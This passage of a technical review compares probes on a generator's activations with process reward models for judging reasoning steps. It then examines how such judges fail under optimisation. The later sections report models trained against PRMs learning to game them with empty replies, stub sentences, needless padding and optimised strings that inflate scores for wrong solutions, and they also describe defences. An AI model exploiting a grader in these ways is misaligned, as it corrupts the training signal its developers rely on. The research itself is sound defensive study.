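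Adding curvature to the input raised the average *ProcessBench* scores of all four judges that Kim and colleagues tested. A small transformer modelled on the one by Ni and colleagues gained the most, rising from 29.3 to 34.7. Simpler attention statistics raised its score only to 31.0, so curvature seems to have an additional benefit. The neural-network probe improved only from 29.9 to 30.4, which could be chance. Extracting the attention and calculating the curvature added about 18% to the time of a forward pass. However, curvature does not identify an interpretable feature that a developer could suppress.

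### Measuring a step's influence

Another group of methods measures how much a step affects the rest of the trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied individual sentences from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

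Their first method is resampling. The model produces 100 rollouts that keep a sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. Bogdan and colleagues discard replacements that mean much the same as the original. They then compare how often the model reaches each final answer a:

influence = Σ_a p_without(a) log( p_without(a) / p_with(a) )

Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 40% of those without it, and otherwise answers 20. The influence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The formula does not use the correct answer, so the result is the same whether 19 or 20 is right. Progress, by contrast, would be positive if 19 is right and negative if 20 is right.

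Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier point tended to have more influence than calculations. But calculations mattered most under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. A calculation may supply the answer, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable.

The second method looks for attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. Each head in an attention module determines which earlier tokens it draws on. Bogdan and colleagues call the focused ones receiver heads and found that they tend to attend to the same sentences, often plans, expressions of doubt and checks. But attention to a sentence does not establish that it influenced later steps, and a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it gets.

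The third method, attention suppression, tests a sentence's influence by blocking all attention to it and measuring how the model's predictions change in each later sentence. This isolates direct effects better than resampling does, but it interrupts the model in a way that never occurred in training.

The three methods agree only modestly. The correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for attention suppression, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the effects. For attention suppression, it rose to 0.34 when the two sentences were fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also captures indirect effects and its results contain random noise. Still, a developer could identify different sentences as important depending on the method.

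Resampling also takes a lot of compute, since 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences adds up to 14,400 for one trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that takes less. It deletes one unit, such as a sentence, and measures how the log probability of each later unit changes. If a later sentence's log probability averages −0.3 per token with the original text and −0.9 after the deletion, the deleted sentence contributed 0.6. The method fits a linear model to these changes. It needs about one forward pass per unit and generates no new text.

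Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, it scored up to 15–30% higher than attention suppression on a measure of how well a method's estimates match the model's behaviour when parts of the text change. However, deleting a sentence can produce unnatural text. AttriCoT measures how much a unit of text supports the exact wording of later sentences, so a unit can score high even if deleting it would not change the final answer.

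### Why influence is not correctness

An example from Bogdan and colleagues shows how a false claim can shape a trace. A model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumed four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19.

As the model followed the 20-digit idea in sentences 6 to 12, the share of rollouts that reached the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. The mistaken idea still influenced its reasoning after it had found the right answer. Attention suppression linked sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck the 20, to a discrepancy it noted in sentence 43 and to its explanation of the error in sentence 66.

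A wrong sentence and the sentence that corrects it can therefore both be highly influential, so an influence score cannot distinguish them. The score can also be low for a false step, as in the earlier factorisation example. A reviewer could use influence to decide which sentences to check first, but would still need to judge whether each one is correct.

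## Comparing the two kinds of judge on the same reasoning

Researchers can run a probe and a PRM on the same steps and see which finds more of the errors. The result shows whether activations or text make the better input only if the two judges are otherwise alike. Both should be scored against the same labels and should have learned the definition of a good step that those labels follow. Their training data should be similar too, so if the probe trained on traces from the generator under test, the PRM should as well. They should also use similar amounts of computation, because the extra computation a slower judge needs could instead be used to sample more solutions.

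ReProbe and HSRM are two probes whose developers compared them with large PRMs. Both comparisons meet some of these conditions and miss others.

### ReProbe on individual steps

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the probe that Ni and colleagues called UHead in their 2025 preprint. The later probe scores one step at a time. For each token in the step, it takes a list of numbers from the frozen generator and compresses it to 512 numbers. A transformer layer then combines information across the tokens. The probe averages the resulting vectors, and a small neural network turns the average into the probability that the step is correct.

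One version of ReProbe reads the generator's attention to the five preceding tokens and its raw scores for the most likely next tokens. The preprint tested only this kind of input, and the 2026 paper adds a version that reads hidden states from every layer. The 2026 paper reports that its probes have under 10 million parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the hidden-state version. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so a single linear layer that compresses them all to 512 numbers would need about 75 million weights.

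Qwen3-8B generated three training traces for each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, about 32,000 in all. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself was then given the correct answer and labelled every step.

Ni and colleagues tested the judges on Qwen3-8B's traces for eight datasets. Three datasets were mathematical, three involved planning trips, meetings or calendars, and two consisted of general-knowledge or science questions. The table gives the average PR-AUC for finding wrong steps.

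| Judge | Mathematics | Planning and questions | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Generator's own probabilities | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.559 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, attention, self-labelled | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, attention, DeepSeek labels | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
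| ReProbe, hidden states, self-labelled | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |

The attention version has the same scores as in the preprint. It trails the best PRM on the mathematics average and does slightly better on the other tasks. Reading hidden states nearly closes the gap in mathematics and widens the lead on the other tasks. Within mathematics, the self-labelled hidden-state version is ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH (0.558 against 0.531) but behind on GSM8K (0.673 against 0.702) and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs (0.264 against 0.310). Each of these tests used 200 problems or fewer, so differences of this size could be chance.

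The results also depend on the generator. The next table gives the PR-AUC over all eight datasets, using the best version of ReProbe for each generator. In thinking mode, the Qwen models write a long free-form trace before answering, and each sentence counts as a step.

| Generator | ReProbe | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.604 | 0.565 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 0.447 | 0.421 | 0.427 |
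| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.518 |
| Phi-4 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.474 |

ReProbe leads for two generators and a PRM leads for the other two. For Qwen3-32B, ReProbe's deficit in mathematics comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scored 0.535 and the PRM scored 0.930. ReProbe was slightly ahead on MATH and ProofNet. The Phi-4 probe used only attention and next-token scores, so a version using hidden states might have done better.

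These results do not hold for simpler probes. When Ni and colleagues replaced ReProbe's transformer with a linear probe that scored each token, the PR-AUC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.582 to about 0.458, well below the best PRMs. More training data helped, as did more varied questions. With 2,000 training questions, the attention version scored 0.507 when the questions were diverse and 0.461 when they were all similar.

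### Selecting and guiding solutions with ReProbe

Ni and colleagues tested best-of-N by sampling ten solutions per problem in mathematics and question answering and five in planning, and rated each solution by its lowest step score. Across the eight datasets, Qwen3-8B averaged 59.8% with a single attempt, 61.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the judge, and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the four versions of ReProbe. A perfect judge would have reached 72.1%.

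ReProbe's lead comes almost entirely from trip planning. Its best version chose a correct plan 17.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the PRM. On the other seven datasets, the two differed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. But one baseline in the preprint, which chose the solution with the fewest steps, reached 23.4% on trip planning.

The preprint also tested a rule based on the generator's own token probabilities. It averaged 62.7% over the eight datasets, level with the best probe, and needs no training. The 2026 paper leaves both rules out of its best-of-N table for Qwen3-8B but includes the probability rule for Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. There, the rule and ReProbe both averaged 60.6% over five datasets, and the best PRM averaged 63.0%. These results give little reason to train a probe for best-of-N.

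The differences were larger when the judges guided a search. In the preprint, the search kept only one candidate at each step, and the two probes averaged 49.9% and 49.1% over eight datasets, compared with 48.8% for the best PRM. In the 2026 paper, Ni and colleagues switched to beam search, which keeps five partial traces, samples five continuations of each and retains the best five of the 25. The table gives the accuracy on four datasets and the average over seven.

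| Judge | MATH | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ScienceQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 92.4 | 95.6 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 89.8 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 91.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88.1 | 95.4 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 70.7 |
| ReProbe, attention, self-labelled | 90.3 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 75.5 |
| ReProbe, attention, DeepSeek labels | 81.8 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 70.0 |
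| ReProbe, hidden states, self-labelled | 84.1 | 97.3 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 73.2 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek labels | 86.8 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 76.6 |

Three of the four versions of ReProbe have a higher average than either PRM. But the best and worst versions differ by 6.6 points, which is more than the best version's lead over the PRMs. DeepSeek's labels raised the hidden-state version's average and lowered the attention version's, with no obvious reason for the difference. On MATH, Qwen3-8B was less accurate with every judge than it was in a single ordinary attempt.

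With beam search, the judges also no longer score the same reasoning, because each judge leads the generator to write different traces. An early choice affects every later step, so a single run with each judge is a noisy measure of its quality.

### Advantages that ReProbe had over the PRMs

Ni and colleagues trained ReProbe on Qwen3-8B's own traces but used the PRMs as released. The PRMs had been trained on solutions from other models, though on far more of them, up to 860,000 compared with 32,000 for ReProbe.

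Training on the generator's own traces could have a large effect. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to guide a beam search by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned the last four layers of a copy of the PRM on traces from the generator and used the copy to guide the same kind of search. The fine-tuning data covered only mathematics problems from PRM800K.

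| Judge guiding the search | MATH | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 70.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 47.9 |
| PRM as released | 77.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 46.0 |
| PRM fine-tuned on the generator's traces | 80.1 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 58.7 |

The released PRM improved accuracy in mathematics but reduced it on science and common-sense questions, while the fine-tuned copy improved accuracy on all three. Fine-tuning added training on mathematics and also changed the prediction target from local validity to continuation value, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. It still shows that a text-based judge can do much better outside mathematics after further training on mathematics alone. ReProbe's advantage on planning and questions may therefore come partly from its training rather than its access to activations.

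The labels also favoured ReProbe. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps for Qwen3-8B under the same instructions as the training steps, which were to look for unnecessary or redundant reasoning as well as logical errors. The PRMs' training labels came from other instructions and methods. ReProbe was probably not just copying DeepSeek-R1's labelling patterns, since its hidden-state version did better when trained on Qwen3-8B's labels. But Qwen3-8B had followed the same instructions, so both versions learned the definition of a bad step used in the test.

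Steps after the first error may also have been hard for the PRMs to judge. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them gets no examples of how to score later steps, whether sound or wrong. The ReProbe test included such steps. More than half of the steps in trip and meeting planning were wrong, and many must have followed an earlier error.

Two of the datasets described as out-of-domain were not completely new to ReProbe. Ni and colleagues chose which training checkpoint to keep partly by its performance on 200 examples from GSM8K, ScienceQA and StrategyQA. The probe did not train on these examples, and it also did well on the planning datasets, which supplied none of them, so the effect on its results is probably small.

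DeepSeek's test labels contain mistakes too. They matched human labels on 95% of about 17,000 PRM800K steps, and on 87% to 99% of steps in smaller samples from six of the test datasets, with ProofNet the lowest. About 82% of the ProofNet steps were labelled "correct", so labelling every step "correct" might have matched the human labels almost as often. The ProofNet scores are therefore weak evidence of which judge checks proofs better.

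The step-level comparison also lacks a trained text baseline that uses only simple features such as a step's length and position. Such a baseline can be strong. Subhnil and colleagues found that none of their probes located the step where a trace failed more accurately than a rule based only on the trace's length.

### HSRM on whole solutions

HSRM, Li and Zhu's transformer, ranks whole solutions rather than individual steps. It reads the generator's last-layer vector at the end of each step, compresses each vector to 256 numbers and passes the sequence through two transformer layers. It then averages the outputs and converts the average into a single score.

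The training labels record only whether each final answer is right. For every pair of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, with scores s⁺ and s⁻, the loss is

L = log( 1 + e^−(s⁺ − s⁻) )

The loss is about 0.31 if the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, and about 1.31 if the scores are swapped. A problem that the generator always solves or always fails provides no pairs, so it has no effect on training. Recognising which problems are hard therefore does not reduce HSRM's loss. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.9% with this pairwise loss and 83.9% with ordinary cross-entropy.

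Li and Zhu trained HSRM for Qwen3 generators with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and used it to choose among eight solutions. On GSM8K, it almost matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The PRM did better on the harder sets, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and especially AIME. HSRM was trained on much less data, with 64 solutions per problem for 500 problems on GSM8K and only 20 on AIME. It could therefore trail on AIME because it had too few training problems, not because the activations lack the information. The AIME test had only 70 problems, so each one changes the accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

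Li and Zhu rated each solution by the PRM's score for its last step, which can miss earlier errors. They did not retrain the PRM on the generators' solutions.

HSRM is only slightly better than very simple methods. Li and Zhu compared it with rules that choose a solution by its length, number of steps, probability or entropy, and reported only the best rule for each generator and dataset.

| Dataset | Best simple rule, 1.7B to 14B | HSRM, 1.7B to 14B |
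|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2, 92.2, 94.3, 95.4 | 85.6, 92.6, 95.0, 95.8 |
| MATH-500 | 76.4, 86.2, 86.8, 87.6 | 77.3, 85.8, 87.0, 87.8 |
| AIME | 7.4, 18.6, 19.3, 21.7 | 9.1, 18.6, 17.7, 21.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0, 49.2, 51.4, 52.5 | 41.6, 50.1, 53.0, 53.1 |

HSRM did better in 12 of the 16 cases, but its average gain was only 0.6 percentage points. This comparison puts HSRM at a disadvantage, because no single rule was best in every case and a user would not know in advance which one would work best.

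HSRM also matched or beat EORM, a text-only judge with about 53 million parameters, in 15 of the 16 cases. A further experiment with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K tested whether such gains come from the input. A judge with 2.6 million parameters that read only the solution's text had a within-problem AUROC of 0.519, close to chance, while HSRM scored 0.714. But Li and Zhu trained the text judge from scratch, so it had to learn both language and arithmetic from solutions to 500 problems, whereas HSRM's input came from a generator that had already learned both. The experiment shows that pretrained activations are useful, but not how HSRM would compare with a pretrained model that reads the text.

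The same point qualifies the claim that HSRM has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than the PRM. That figure leaves out the generator, which does most of the interpretation of the solution. Someone already running the generator needs far fewer additional parameters for HSRM than for the PRM, but this doesn't show that two million parameters alone are enough to check mathematics.

An experiment with thinking mode shows that ranking solutions can be very different from judging steps. On MATH-500, Li and Zhu trained one HSRM on vectors from the whole output and another only on vectors from the final answer that follows the long reasoning. Using only the final answer raised the AUROC within a problem by 0.067, to 0.736, for Qwen3-1.7B, and by about three times as much, to 0.884, for Qwen3-4B. HSRM ranked solutions better without the vectors from the reasoning, perhaps because those vectors also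 reflect mistakes that the generator later corrects.

### The missing experiment

A fairer experiment would start with traces from one generator and step labels that people had checked. Researchers would train a probe on the generator's activations and fine-tune a copy of the generator as a PRM, using the same traces and labels for both. Before fine-tuning, the copy's activations on a trace are the same as the generator's, so any advantage the PRM had over the probe would come from changing the model's weights.

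Another useful judge would be an identical probe on the activations of a different frozen model that reads the same traces. If the two models were about equally good at the subject and the generator's probe found more errors, this would suggest that the generator's activations carry extra information about its own mistakes. If the two probes did equally well, activations from any capable model that reads the traces might be enough. The experiment should also include a text baseline, test on new problems and report how long each judge takes.

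For whole solutions, Guo and colleagues came fairly close with their comparison of SWIFT and the fine-tuned EurusRM-7B.

Fadeeva and colleagues come closer to the missing experiment for steps. They generated three traces for each of 10,828 PRM800K problems and sampled ten continuations from each partial trace. They appear to have used these traces and rollout labels to train both the fine-tuned PRM described above and a version of ReProbe that reads the generator's last layer. Both judges were therefore trained to predict continuation value, using similar new data.

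The PRM still had an advantage because it had learned to judge mathematics before this training began. It also had 46 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 to 19 million for ReProbe. For local validity, Fadeeva and colleagues trained ReProbe but left the PRM as released. They measured the accuracy of final answers after a guided search, which depends on the search method as well as the judge. Scoring both judges on one fixed set of steps would compare them more directly.

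### Costs and access

ReProbe reduces running time much less than it reduces the number of parameters. Ni and colleagues found that ReProbe took 13 to 14 seconds on 500 MATH solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B took 34 seconds. The larger speed-ups they report, of up to 25 times, partly reflect differences in software, since one PRM with only 1.5 billion parameters took more than eight minutes.

Retraining ReProbe takes fairly little compute. The hidden-state version trains in about four GPU-hours. The attention version takes about 32, because extracting attention weights rules out faster ways of computing attention. The paper gives the cost of labelling the training traces as about $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another. Neither probe has to build a graph for every step, as CRV does.

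Both papers also tried judges that combine text with the generator's internal signals. The table covers each judge on its own.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | ReProbe | HSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Each step | Each step | A whole solution |
| Stated size | About 7 billion parameters | Under 10 million | 2.1 to 3.4 million |
| Work after generation | A large model reads the whole text | A small transformer reads features of every token | A small transformer reads up to 100 vectors |
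| Access to the generator | Text only | Hidden states, or attention weights and next-token scores | Hidden states |
| Labels for training | Step labels from rollouts and a language model, filtered from 860,000 solutions | A language model's verdict on every step of about 32,000 traces | Right or wrong for 64 final answers to each of 20 to 500 problems |
| If the generator changes | Runs unchanged, but may be less accurate | Needs new traces, labels and training | Needs new solutions, labels and training |

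## Testing whether the score survives being optimised

A judge that is accurate on ordinary traces can still fail once a system selects or trains for high scores. Optimisation favours anything that raises the score, including both sound reasoning and whatever the judge wrongly scores as sound.

Suppose 1% of a generator's solutions are wrong but have a feature that makes the judge score them above everything else. These solutions barely lower the judge's accuracy on a random sample, but best-of-N returns one whenever it is among the N solutions, which happens 8% of the time for N = 8, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it changes what the generator writes, while best-of-N only chooses from its existing output. Each update makes high-scoring text more likely, so the generator can end up writing such solutions almost every time.

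Real PRMs often withstand selection better than the judge in this example. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem. The chosen answer was correct for 91.6% of GSM8K problems and 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 89.7% and 57.4% for a majority vote. They report results only for 1,024 solutions, so accuracy may have been higher with fewer. The same PRM eventually failed when they used it as the only training reward.

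### Sums, minimums and needless steps

In reinforcement learning, the credit for a step usually depends on its own reward and all the later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the PRM's score for step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1, the credit for the first step is the sum of all the scores. If most steps score above zero, a generator can then increase its reward by writing more steps.

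| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, four steps | 0.9 each | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Sound, with four needless restatements added | 0.9 each | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, eight steps | Seven at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.1 |

The sum rewards the restatements and ranks the wrong solution above the short sound one. The minimum does neither.

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, trains on an approximation of the minimum. It gives each step a new reward:

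r*ₜ = rₜ × exp(−rₜ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 become about 0.0003, 0.1 and 0.0003. The sum of the new rewards is close to the lowest original score, so software that adds up rewards works without further changes. The worst step and those before it receive almost the same credit, while later steps receive almost none.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two rules by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the model's starting 39.5%. One response from training had three opening steps of general thinking, followed by six solution steps, some wrong. The sum made the opening steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, which taught the model to discuss problems without solving them.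 With the minimum, the model remained stable for over 200 training steps.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers | 48.3% |
| PRM with the minimum | 48.3% |
| PRM with the minimum, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the PRM alone, but the five benchmark results it lists average 48.3%. The mixed reward's lead over the PRM alone comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the model trained with the mixed reward solved 33 and the model trained with the PRM alone solved 24. The PRM did speed up learning, as the model reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps it needed with final-answer rewards.

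These figures are for the best saved version of each model. With the PRM as the only reward, hacking began at about training step 270. The PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or to write nothing. A PRM that reads from left to right scores such a reply without taking into account that no solution follows. Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the incentive to pad, but it still encourages the model to write little, because every extra step is another chance of a low score.

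Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiment. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards in another run, training collapsed. Long, repetitive responses that ended in correct answers appeared at step 361, and accuracy dropped sharply within five updates. Neither the check on the final answer nor the PRM penalised the repetition.

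DeepSeek decided against PRMs for its R1 reasoning model. Cheng and colleagues note that its 2025 report classed them as an unsuccessful attempt, and cite it on the risk of reward hacking. Their own results suggest that the way a system combines step scores can contribute to reward hacking, but when the PRM was the only reward, changing how the scores were combined only delayed it.

### Three levels of pressure on a PRM

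Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested open PRMs from Skywork and Qwen under increasing pressure, first by editing existing solutions, then by searching for inputs that raise the scores of flawed solutions, and finally by training a generator to maximise the score. To score a whole solution, they used the last step's score for the Skywork PRMs, which estimate the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is meant to detect errors.

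For the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions from *ProcessBench*. A good PRM should ignore changes in wording and lower its score when an edit breaks the reasoning or the question no longer fits the solution. The table gives the average change in score for some of the edits.

| Edit | Qwen PRM, 7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add needless words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
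| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless edits barely changed either PRM's scores, but harmful edits had uneven effects. It is less clear which PRM handles an unrelated question better. According to the paper's main text, Skywork reliably penalises it, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen mostly misses it. In the table, however, the average drop is slightly larger for Qwen. These averages also depend on the starting scores, since a solution that starts at 0.2 can lose at most 0.2.

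The second test used optimised strings of text that contain no valid reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues developed the strings on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then added them to eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems. With the longest strings, the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The average from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the average from the Qwen PRM fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

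Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum step score protected the Qwen PRM, because text that raises one step's score can lower another's. The search may also have worked badly on this model. The strings lowered Qwen's average score from 0.658 to 0.437 even on the solutions used to develop them, so the result doesn't show that a better search would fail.

The third test comes closest to how a developer might use a PRM. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This resembles the empty replies that Cheng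 and colleagues found, also with a score based on the worst step.

To measure how much style contributed to Skywork's higher scores, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained generator's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, keeping the mathematics the same. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but rephrasing reduced it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43

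or 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% need not reflect better reasoning. It could come from anything that survives rephrasing, such as a more elaborate but still mistaken argument.

Rephrasing had changed the larger Skywork PRM's scores for ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller version is similar, training revealed a sensitivity to style that did not show up in the test on ordinary solutions.

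The low accuracy is harder to interpret. AIME problems are very difficult for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Tiwari and colleagues report no control run with rewards for correct answers, which might also have produced little improvement. Cheng and colleagues used larger generators and easier problems, and their PRM reward improved accuracy before the hacking began. But the difficulty of the problems cannot explain why the PRMs gave such high scores to wrong or empty solutions.

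### Making reward models harder to fool

One response is to train the PRM against an opponent. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy, the attacker, rewrites correct steps from MATH solutions, and the other, the PRM, judges the results. The attacker earns 1 point for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for one that it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each right verdict and loses one for each mistake. As the PRM improves, the attacker has to write subtler errors. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct. The errors come from both current and earlier versions of the attacker, so that the PRM does not lose its ability to catch older kinds of error.

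Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by this PRM were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than those guided by the strongest other PRM. On a simple average over five mathematics benchmarks, four solvers scored 1.8 to 2.9 points higher with it than with ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on data from tree search. It was never ahead on MATH, the source of its training problems, so the gain came from less familiar problems. One weakness is that an automatic comparison with a reference solution decides whether the attacker's steps are correct, and it could reject a valid alternative. The results also come from guiding solvers with up to five candidates per step, which is much milder pressure than training, so they do not show whether the PRM would avoid the collapses described above.

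A developer could also search a PRM systematically for weaknesses before using it. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started from correct GSM8K solutions and looked for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the PRM's score. They sorted the edits into 25 cells by type and size and kept the most damaging one in each, which shows whether a PRM has one weakness or several.

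For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 such edits when the solution's score was the mean of its step scores, and only one when it was the minimum. The 44 edits affected about 17% of 107 problems, and the largest increase was 0.294. Most increases were small, and only about 4% of problems had one above 0.1. A PRM from another developer, RLHFlow, gave increases of at most 0.005.

The main cause was padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average of ū, the mean changes by

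( m / (k + m) ) × ( ū − r̄ )

Adding four steps that average 0.95 to four that average 0.70 raises the mean to 0.825, even if one of the original steps is false. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, but rewriting the worst step can. On harder MATH problems, 19 edits still succeeded when the minimum was used, but the largest increase was 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the mean.

Repairing most of the archive's cells does not guarantee that the worst remaining weakness is small. If a developer repairs 24 of the 25 cells, at most 4% of the cells still have a serious weakness, but the unrepaired cell could contain the worst one. Shihab and Afrin demonstrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells. After they repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as severe as the original worst.

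A worst-case guarantee needs more information:

worst increase ≤ ε + L × r

Here ε is the largest increase among the tested edits after repair, r is the greatest distance from any possible edit to the nearest tested one, and L limits how quickly the increase can change with distance. For the Qwen PRM, Shihab and Afrin use ε = 0.02, L = 0.46 and r = 1, which gives 0.48, higher than any increase they found. They treat this only as an illustration, because L comes from observed examples and is not a proven limit. A grid of 25 types of edit is also far from covering everything a generator could write.

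Fine-tuning on the edits the search found made the Qwen PRM more robust. On 54 separate problems, a new search succeeded on eight before the repair and on two to four after it. The largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, depending on the run. Edits chosen at random worked just as well for the repair, so the archive's advantage is in showing where the weaknesses are. Shihab and Afrin did not train a generator against the repaired PRM.

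*HARVE* takes a different approach and changes the reward model by using its own activations. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested it on eight general reward models, which give one score to a whole response, and on no PRMs. In these models, the score is w · h, where h is the last layer's vector and w is the vector of weights in the output head. The method starts with pairs of responses in which the model prefers a flawed response to a good one. Averaging the differences between their activations, separately for each type of flaw, gives directions associated with being fooled. HARVE then removes the part of w that lies along these directions:

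w_new = w − α P w

where P projects a vector onto the directions and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose w = (2, 1), the good response has h = (0, 2) and the flawed one has h = (1.5, 0.5). Their scores are 2 and 3.5. If the first coordinate is the direction to remove, and α = 1, the new weights are (0, 1) and the scores become 2 and 0.5.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of responses, many about law and compliance. After the edit, the reward models chose the good response on the types of flaw that HARVE targeted 21.1 percentage points more often than before, and 13.7 points more often than after the better of two kinds of fine-tuning. On other flaws, five models improved and three got slightly worse, although the paper describes all eight as improving. On the mathematics part of another benchmark, five improved and three got worse, one by more than seven points.

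The same edit could in principle apply to a PRM with a single linear output layer. However, Liu and colleagues did not use the edited models for training or best-of-N selection. A generator trained against an edited model could still exploit weaknesses missing from the examples, because the edit removes only the directions those examples reveal.

### Probes under the same pressure

A probe on the generator's activations is not immune to this problem, because training the generator changes what the probe reads. Let θ₀ be the generator's weights before training and θ its current weights. There are two ways to calculate the reward for step t:

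reward from current activations = g′( h_θ(x, r₁…rₜ) )

reward from a frozen copy = g′( h_θ₀(x, r₁…rₜ) )

When the probe is applied to the generator's current activations, the reward can rise because the generator writes different text or because the same text now produces different activations. Taking the activations from a frozen copy of the generator rules out the second possibility, because the probe's score then depends only on the text, as a PRM's does. The generator can still learn to write text that the probe overrates.

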